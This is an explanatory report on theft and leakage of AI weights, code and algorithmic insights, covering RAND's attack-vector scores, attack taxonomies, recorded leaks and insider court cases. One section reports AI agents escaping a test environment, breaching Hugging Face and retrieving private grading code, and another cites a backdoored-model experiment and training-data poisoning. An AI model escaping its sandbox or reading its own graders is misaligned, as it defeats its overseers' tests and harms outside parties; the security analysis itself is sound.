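| Undermining the access controls | 4 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 3–5 |
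| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Physical access to systems | 7 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 1 | 1–4 | 5 |

An amateur has the best chance when exploiting outdated software and careless or deceived staff, where the scores reach 3. The gap between attackers is widest in the human intelligence category, where every vector scores 1 for an amateur and 5 for a top state operation.

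RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attacker will probably steal them. RAND also assumed an average technology company with only basic security as the victim, and it scored the most capable attacker in each class. A well-defended developer should therefore do better against a typical attacker than the scores suggest.

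However, each score applies to a single operation. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, which RAND would score as 1, twenty independent attempts would have about an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a developer may fix a weakness after the first failure, but an attack with a low score could still be likely to succeed at least once if many people try it.

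Scores of this kind can show a developer which routes it has overlooked and which are easiest for a given attacker. They can't show how often anyone steals AI technology, because they don't measure how many people try. Counting detected thefts doesn't show how often it happens either. RAND notes that most of the skilled, persistent groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

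Some of the scores are also more reliable than others. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, but differed widely about side channels. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Side channels and model extraction both score 1 up to OC3, 2 at OC4 and 3 at OC5, but these scores are more precise than the expert judgments behind them. RAND warned that all five AI-specific vectors could change very rapidly, and its scores are now more than two years old.

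### From scores to security levels

Each capacity has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states.

RAND assigned each defence to a level by finding the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on the relevant vector. Defences against model extraction therefore start at SL4, because OC4 is the weakest class to score 2, and defences against distillation start at SL3, because OC3 already scores 2. The researchers then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly so that one defence would still hold if another failed. The levels are therefore a considered opinion about what would be enough, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard.

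### Forty-four routes to an insight

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, keeping its nine categories and five capacities. Their main evidence came from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and its worksheets. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for past cases. Almost all the participants were security specialists, three of them in human intelligence. The list of expertise includes only one person in AI research and one in AI safety.

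The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could mitigate it. The researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' strength with the defenders' to find where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

These numbers look like the 2024 scores but probably measure something different. If a 5 means that nearly all the experts answered yes, it shows they agree that an attack is feasible, but most attempts could still fail. Readers can't check the ranking, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not publish the individual scores. The appendix they cite for those scores is about dividing up secrets inside a company.

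Their list has 44 vectors, including six that they describe as new and specific to insights:

- drawing a secret out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation;
- learning it from a former employee;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- placing a recording device inside one;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

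The first five need no hacking and suit secrets short enough to overhear, read or remember.

The list grew from 38 vectors to 44, but more than six entries changed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label six vectors as new and describe the other 38 as inherited, though only 30 of those match the 2024 list by name. The remaining eight are unlabeled additions, and eight of the original vectors are gone. The four categories about breaking into computers shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while the two about physical access and access to data or networks, which now include much more surveillance, grow from 10 to 18. Some entries also overlap. For instance, a hidden microphone fits both the new vector for recording devices and an older one for eavesdropping. The total depends on how finely the researchers divided the methods, so the increase doesn't mean that the experts found six more ways to steal.

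Distillation is one of the vectors that disappeared from the list, though model extraction stayed. Distillation was possibly left out because a model trained on another model's answers may copy its abilities without revealing how the developer produced them.

### People and ordinary mistakes

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, including both spies and employees who give something away in a conference talk or casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at every capacity, including OC1. In 2024, the same category scored 1 throughout for amateurs.

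Most of that difference probably comes from the change of subject. An amateur is unlikely to bribe someone into handing over terabytes of weights, but anyone can ask a researcher a technical question at a party. The switch to yes-or-no ratings may also account for some of it.

The experts also judged several routes outside that category feasible for attackers at all five capacities, including using exposed passwords and keys, exploiting badly configured systems or compromised software components, and tricking staff into granting access. Such attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. The experts considered tampering with hardware before delivery much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who rarely have the necessary physical access or contacts with manufacturers.

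Much of the supporting evidence comes from outside AI. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. These examples show that the methods work against offices and embassies. The comparison with AI laboratories is fair because they have offices too, but it does not show how often AI secrets are stolen.

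The evidence for poisoned training data comes from an experiment by Anthropic. Its researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has used such a hidden trigger to steal an insight.

The list covers every loss of confidentiality, so it also includes events that are hard to call theft. For example, an internal coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might show an engineer code from a project they have no permission to see. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the engineer may not realise that the code is secret.

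### Dividing up the secret

RAND's second security level for weights requires a developer to keep them on servers and off laptops. A rule like that would not work for insights, because researchers need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on the levels for weights. Their main addition is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them.

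They illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read.
- At ISL2, the other team's leader gives her a summary, because she doesn't need the full recipe.
- At ISL3, each team has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. An authorised researcher prepares a summary without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel.
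- At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that can identify the source of a leak.
- At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. The teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody may work on it from home.

These levels also affect what counts as unauthorised. A colleague who pastes the recipe into the company chat may not break any rules if the company shares everything internally. At ISL3, the same act would breach a signed agreement. Compartments would also help a developer persuade a court that it took reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret, as trade-secret law requires.

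The experts agreed on the basic levels but disagreed about the expensive ones. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential for defending against states, while some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that the rooms were necessary or worth the cost. Only 20 experts took part, so a different mix of careers might have produced different upper levels.

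### Stealing a file and querying a model

Two general catalogues of attacks on AI systems classify these routes differently. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, created *ATLAS* (2020) and still updates it. The July 2026 version groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or goals, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. One is exfiltration, where the attacker tries to steal "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". In MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection*, artifacts include models, datasets and the data produced when someone interacts with a model.

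ATLAS has separate entries for the two ways of getting a model out. One covers ordinary hacking. PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, describes taking artifacts by "traditional cyber means". The other, MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, covers private information that leaks through a model's answers. Model extraction, also called distillation, is one form of this leakage. According to MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the attacker queries a private model repeatedly, collects the answers into a dataset, and trains a separate model to mimic the original.

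MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* then treats both routes as leading to the same harm, in which an attacker who has "stolen" the model has unlimited use of the service without paying its owner. This is accurate for a weight file but overstates what an attacker can do with a functional copy, which may match the original only on some tasks.

NIST, the American standards agency, defines its subject more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which excludes copying a weight file with a stolen password. Its index lists model extraction as a privacy compromise, alongside attacks that reveal training data, but only for predictive AI, meaning systems that do things like classify images. For generative AI, which includes language models, the index has entries for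 extracting prompts and data but none for extracting the model.

| Route | RAND, 2024 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | MITRE's ATLAS | NIST's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Mainly the four categories on code, credentials and access controls | The same four, with fewer vectors | Several tactics, ending in exfiltration | No entry |
| Insiders | Mainly human intelligence | Human intelligence, with former employees added | No tactic of their own | No entry |
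| Side channels | Access to data or networks | The same, with more kinds of surveillance | No tactic of their own | No entry |
| Queries | AI-specific: extraction and distillation | AI-specific: extraction only | Exfiltration through the model's API | Privacy compromise, for predictive AI |

The last two columns have gaps because the MITRE and NIST catalogues concentrate on what is distinctive about attacking AI and leave out threats that any company faces, such as a bribed employee. A developer that planned its security from NIST's index alone would miss most of the routes that RAND's experts considered easiest.

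The schemes also use "model extraction" for different things. *Model extraction and theft*, a draft threat description from the security-standards body HITRUST, quotes the NIST glossary, which defines the aim of extraction as obtaining a model's architecture and parameters. MITRE's definition requires only a functional copy. RAND's 2024 list uses "extraction" for inferring a model's weights and "distillation" for imitating the model. A company that reports a "model extraction attack" may therefore have lost some of its model's parameters, or it may have found a rival training on its model's answers.

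## Recorded intrusions and leaks

News reports use "breach" as loosely as security catalogues use "extraction". The word can refer to four different events:

- access, when someone reaches the system that holds an asset;
- viewing, when they read what is there;
- copying out, when the asset moves to a place its holder does not control;
- use, when someone runs the model, builds on the code or sells either of them.

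OpenAI distinguished these events unusually clearly in May 2026, after criminals hid malware in TanStack, a popular collection of free software components. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices and reached some of the internal code repositories they could open. It copied a limited amount of credential material, such as the passwords and keys that let people or programs into other systems. OpenAI concluded that the malware had copied no other information or code, and saw no sign that anyone had misused the credentials. This is the company's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

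The attackers therefore had access to source code but apparently took only keys. RAND's 2024 study might still count this as a successful attack, since it counts any step that brings an attacker closer to the weights. But if OpenAI's account is right, the attackers didn't take any AI technology.

Which of the four events matters most depends on the asset. Reading an algorithmic insight can be enough to take it, because the reader may remember it. Nobody can take a model by looking at its weights, so what matters for weights is whether someone copied the file out and whether anyone ran it.

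### Weights that spread online

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. The leaker has not been publicly identified. It was probably an approved researcher, who would have had permission to download and study the weights but not to share them. That June, US senator Hawley (2023) complained in a letter to Meta of the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing it this way.

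The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Even so, The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

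The evidence on NovelAI, an AI image and text service, is thinner. In November 2022 its owner, Anlatan, sent Google takedown notices about people distributing "leaked checkpoint" files (saved copies of a model's weights). A post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces the notices. They are good evidence that weights leaked and that Anlatan objected, but they do not show who took the files or how.

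People who downloaded these models knowing where they came from may have been liable. Under the US Code (2021), using a secret can be misappropriation if the user has reason to know that it came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. The owner would have to show that the weights were secret at the time. Mistral would have found that hard, since Mensch said the company had distributed the old model "quite openly".

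As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed theft of the weights of a leading closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The most relevant recent breach was at Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In the second, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include models that customers had trained, so it is unclear whether any weights were taken.

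### Design details and source code

An intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 is the closest recorded case to a theft of algorithmic insights. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. All this comes from two people who spoke to the *New York Times*, as summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024).

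If the forum posts contained trade secrets, the hacker misappropriated them just by reading them, because hacking is an improper means of acquiring a secret and the law does not require the thief to copy a file. The reports don't specify which details the hacker saw, and forum posts can range from training recipes to office gossip. Nobody has publicly linked the intrusion to a later model elsewhere, but a borrowed idea might be impossible to detect.

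The attack that reached OpenAI through TanStack in May 2026 also hit Mistral, where the hackers claimed to have taken much more. The group, known as TeamPCP, advertised 450 internal code repositories, totaling about five gigabytes, for up to $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the sellers said the code covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and running models. They threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week.

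Five gigabytes is too little to hold a large model. At two bytes per parameter, it would fit about 2.5 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of Kimi K3's count. It is also far easier to move unnoticed than Kimi K3's weights. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about 11 hours, compared with 144 days for the weights. The code may have been valuable despite its low price, because most buyers on a criminal forum lack the chips and engineers to exploit it.

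Mistral's statements are hard to reconcile. It told reporters that the attackers had compromised a code-management system, but that the affected data was not part of its core repositories. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) reported one affected developer device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", and did not mention stolen repositories. Both accounts could be true if the company doesn't count its code-management system as global infrastructure. A customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that hackers were selling what they said was Mistral's training code.

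Suno, which makes a music generator, confirmed the loss of source code but played down its importance. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the incident mainly involved outdated code. The code reportedly details how Suno collected millions of songs for training. It might be of little use to a rival but very useful to musicians who object to the collecting. A hacker who wanted only to expose the practice, not to enrich anyone, would have committed a computer crime but perhaps not trade-secret theft.

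### Running a model without taking it

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

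If the report is right, these outsiders used the model without copying anything out. Anthropic could end their use by closing the connection, whereas someone with the weights could have kept running the model indefinitely. Using another person's access in this way may well be computer misuse, but it is closer to unauthorized use of a service than to theft of the model.

The table applies the trade-secret definition and the wording that RAND's researchers use, which covers acquiring, exfiltrating or transferring an asset without authorisation.

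| Case | What left | Known use | Trade-secret misappropriation? | Unauthorised taking in RAND's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights | People distributed them | Unclear, because the route is unknown | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Widespread | By the leaker, if Meta's terms imposed secrecy | Yes |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details | None known | Yes, if the details qualified as secrets | Yes |
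| Miqu, 2024 | Weights | Widespread testing | Doubtful, given the open distribution | Yes |
| Suno, 2025 | Source code | Reporting on Suno's data collection | Probably | Yes, if the code contained insights |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No sign of weights | Outsiders reportedly ran the model | Doubtful | No, only access |
| OpenAI repositories, 2026 | Credentials | None seen | Not of AI technology | No, only a step towards it |
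| Mistral repositories, 2026 | Source code, by the hackers' account | Hackers offered it for sale | Yes, if their account is true | Yes, if their account is true |

RAND's wording covers more of these cases than the law does, mainly because it doesn't require the holder to have guarded the asset properly.

### Is someone who downloads a leaked file a thief?

Anthropic exposed its own material twice within a week in March 2026. On 26 March, according to BeyondMachines, a badly configured publishing system revealed about 3,000 unpublished items, including draft blog posts about the unreleased Mythos model. On 31 March a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that the latest release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, included a file with the tool's full source code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that copies appeared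 in multiple public repositories within hours. Anthropic blamed "human error, not a security breach".

The release exposed about 512,000 lines of code, the tool's built-in instructions and switches for unreleased features, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026). It did not include model weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the software that lets a model use tools among the inference insights, so competitors could have learned something valuable.

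Downloading the code was not theft. Anthropic had put it on a public registry, and anyone who installed that version of Claude Code received the source, perhaps without noticing. Even someone who looked for the file after reading Shou's post used no bribery, deception or espionage to get it.

Anthropic's statement explained how the code had got out, so a rival who read it and then used the code to copy the tool's methods could have been liable under the federal clause on accident or mistake, provided that the code was still secret. The code probably did not stay secret for long. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, notes that courts weigh all the circumstances, but that universal public availability generally ends protection. One site that hosted the code was beyond the practical reach of takedown notices and publicly refused to remove it. The period in which a downloader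 could know of the mistake and misuse the code while it was still secret may therefore have lasted only hours.

A defendant could also argue that Anthropic had not taken reasonable precautions. BeyondMachines mentions an analysis in which outside programmers found that an earlier version of Claude Code had exposed its source in much the same way in February 2025. A repeated packaging error looks more like carelessness than a single one does.

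Anthropic mostly relied on copyright instead. Freire, a lawyer, writes that its notices removed more than 8,000 copies from GitHub, the code-hosting site. That figure probably overstates the notices' effect. IANS Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) reports that the roughly 8,100 blocked repositories included legitimate projects and that Anthropic withdrew most of the notices.

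Copyright may not cover all of the leaked code. The law firm Bean Kinney points out that American copyright requires a human author, and that the tool's lead engineer had said Claude wrote all of his recent contributions. Within hours of the leak, someone had used AI to produce a rewritten version. A rewrite might avoid copying the original's expression, but Bean Kinney warns that feeding leaked code into an AI system could itself lead to a trade-secret or contract claim.

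A person who downloads a file that its owner published by accident is not a thief, but may break the law later by using or sharing it. People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights were in a weaker legal position, because they got them through someone's apparent breach of trust rather than from the owner.

### When an AI agent does the taking

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it said "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted by DW). OpenAI then said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident in August, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

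*AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents got into the company's research computers on 19 July and retrieved its private grading code, the software that scores a model's work.

The civil definition of misappropriation, in the text on GovInfo, applies only to a trade secret "of another", so OpenAI could not misappropriate its own code. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the code reached an outsider. The agents still obtained something that OpenAI had meant to keep from them. OpenAI kept its exclusivity but could no longer trust the test, as when a student finds the mark scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition could cover this as an unauthorised acquisition, if a program can count as the acquirer.

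The intrusion at Hugging Face had an outside victim, but criminal trade-secret law is hard to apply to it because the crime depends on what the thief knew and intended. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they would have to show that a person or company had that knowledge and intent. In Robert Morris's case, a program also carried out the intrusion, but Morris had released it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says its models escaped from a test.

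A company can become responsible later, though. If its agent brings back a rival's training recipe that nobody asked for, staff have reason to know that the recipe is someone else's secret once they realise where it came from. If they use it after that, the rival could sue under the clause on accident or mistake. The rival might prefer to argue that the recipe came through improper means, but one of the relevant clauses refers to a "person" who used such means, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's conduct counts as the company's own.

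On this reading, theft requires a person or organisation that intends the taking or knowingly profits from it, while unauthorised acquisition does not. A hacker who directs an agent to copy a weight file is still a thief. If an agent copies the file when nobody wanted it to, the developer loses secrecy just the same, but there may be nobody to prosecute for theft.

### Why silence proves little

Most of these cases became public because someone other than the victim revealed them. The LLaMA and Miqu weights appeared on a message board, TeamPCP advertised Mistral's code for sale, and the Claude Code leak was visible to anyone who looked. Anonymous sources told a newspaper about the OpenAI forum breach. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and ran it privately would leave none of these traces, so the public record heavily over-represents thieves who boast, sell or publish.

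Victims also choose what to reveal. OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*), but the public did not learn of it until July 2024. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reports that the company did not tell law enforcement either, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Suno knew about its breach in November 2025, about eight months before the public did. Newer laws such as California's would not necessarily have changed this, since nobody was hurt.

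Even a victim that notices an intrusion may not know who was behind it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but at first could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company (James, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, 2026).

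Counting headlines can also overstate the number of thefts. On 17 September 2026 someone again offered Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, and the company denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on sale looked much like the code from May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026), so there was probably only one theft.

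On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, accused of being leading members of TeamPCP. *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026) reports that, according to the police, the group compromised more than a thousand organisations. A trial could test the hackers' claims about Mistral's repositories against evidence from the hackers' computers, which neither a sales advert nor a company's advisory can provide.

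## Insiders: what the court cases show

American courts have tested this kind of evidence against insiders, people whose job or contract gives them access to what they take. Court records tend to be more detailed than a company's own account because investigators can seize devices and each side can challenge the other's witnesses. The fullest record so far comes from *United States v. Linwei Ding*, the case of a Google engineer who copied designs for the company's AI data centres.

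### What Ding could open and how he copied it

Google hired Ding in 2019. He worked on software that improves the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that many developers use for AI. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job allowed him to read confidential material about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it and the models it supported. His employment agreement required him to keep this material strictly confidential, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies after he left.

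Ding began moving documents out on 21 May 2022. He copied their contents into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded the PDFs to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until 2 May 2023, but the charges cover only June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The charges include no computer crime, which is unsurprising after *Van Buren* because Ding had permission to read this kind of material.

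By the government's count, Ding transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors built their case on 105 of those documents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, all 14,000 pages would total only 14 gigabytes. A traffic limit designed to protect weights would probably have missed the transfer, especially as he spread the uploads over a year.

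The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories:

- Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself. They cover the inner workings of the chip's four main components, the design and performance of TPU chips and machines, and the software that shares out work among them.
- Two concern GPUs, which Google buys from another company. One covers the machines and systems that Google designed to hold and connect them, and the other covers the software that coordinates them.
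- Two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines. One covers part of its chip and the other its software.

The documents describe the equipment that trains and runs models, not a model's weights, architecture or training recipe. The chip designs seem to fall outside Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of an algorithmic insight. The software designs come closer, because a better way of coordinating thousands of chips can make training much more efficient. The court did not have to classify the designs, since almost any technical information can be a trade secret.

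### Two companies in China

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped Rongshu pitch to investors there.

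By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system, software that assigns work to the thousands of chips in a data centre. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, agreed to invest in return for a 7 per cent stake. In November 2023 Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

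Google first noticed something wrong when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. At his request, a colleague was scanning his badge at the office entrance so that he would appear to be at work in the United States. Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

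Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Google already had records of his network activity, but apparently nobody had a reason to check them until then. When it searched them, it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the last of which was nearly eight months old.

### Theft, but not espionage

Ding stood trial in San Francisco for 11 days. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, one of each for every category of trade secret. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

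The defence had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). Prosecutors had alleged that only staff whose work related to the seven categories could see them. Both could be true, since the 105 documents were about one in twelve of those he copied. Juries don't give reasons, but this one could not properly have convicted him without finding Google's precautions reasonable.

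Ding's lawyers also stressed that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That is a weak defence to theft, because the statute punishes unauthorized copying done with the required intent. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

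The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Before the trial, Chhabria ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that the government had sponsored the theft or received any secrets, but that the benefit had to be to the state, not just to Ding or to China as a country (Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025)). The prosecutors' main evidence was a Zhisuan memo about serving government agencies and universities, and Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Both dated from December 2023, about eight months after the last upload in the charges.

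To close this gap, prosecutors argued that a jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also argued that he had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer.

Neither argument persuaded Chhabria. At a hearing in May he called the inference about Ding's earlier intent "too great a leap", and said he didn't understand how it could be theft to move already stolen files to another medium. In June he added that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft (Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the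 secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

If Chhabria's reasoning survives appeal, an insider's theft is complete once they copy the material out without permission, and the court judges their intent as of that moment. A plan formed later doesn't turn the theft into espionage, but sending the files to a government agency could itself be espionage, because the statutes also cover transmitting a secret.

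On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to calculate when the owner still has the originals and the thief has built nothing.

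The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on espionage, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The American government has also acted against the companies. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets". China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing. The sanctions are weaker evidence of what Zhisuan did than the verdict is of what Ding did, because the State Department did not have to convince a jury.

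### When a rival hires the insider

Ding stole for himself and his own start-up, so his trial did not address when an established company is responsible for secrets that a new recruit may bring. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, raised that question in two lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

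The case against OpenAI centred on eight engineers and executives who had left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what xAI alleged about seven of them:

- One engineer uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to him.
- Another person copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting where Elon Musk discussed the company's plans.
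- Two kept work chats on their own devices after leaving and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party.
- One, after starting at OpenAI, tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about making data centres more efficient.
- Two simply left for OpenAI. xAI did not allege that they took anything.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI file a revised version. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not decide what the former employees had done. Lin thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of them. But xAI had sued only OpenAI, and had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

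Two of the departing employees used an encrypted messaging app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they copied files. Lin considered this too little to infer that OpenAI was behind the copying. She also wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". An employer has therefore not necessarily acquired or used a secret just because a recruit still has a copy at home, though this doesn't excuse an employee who obtained the files improperly.

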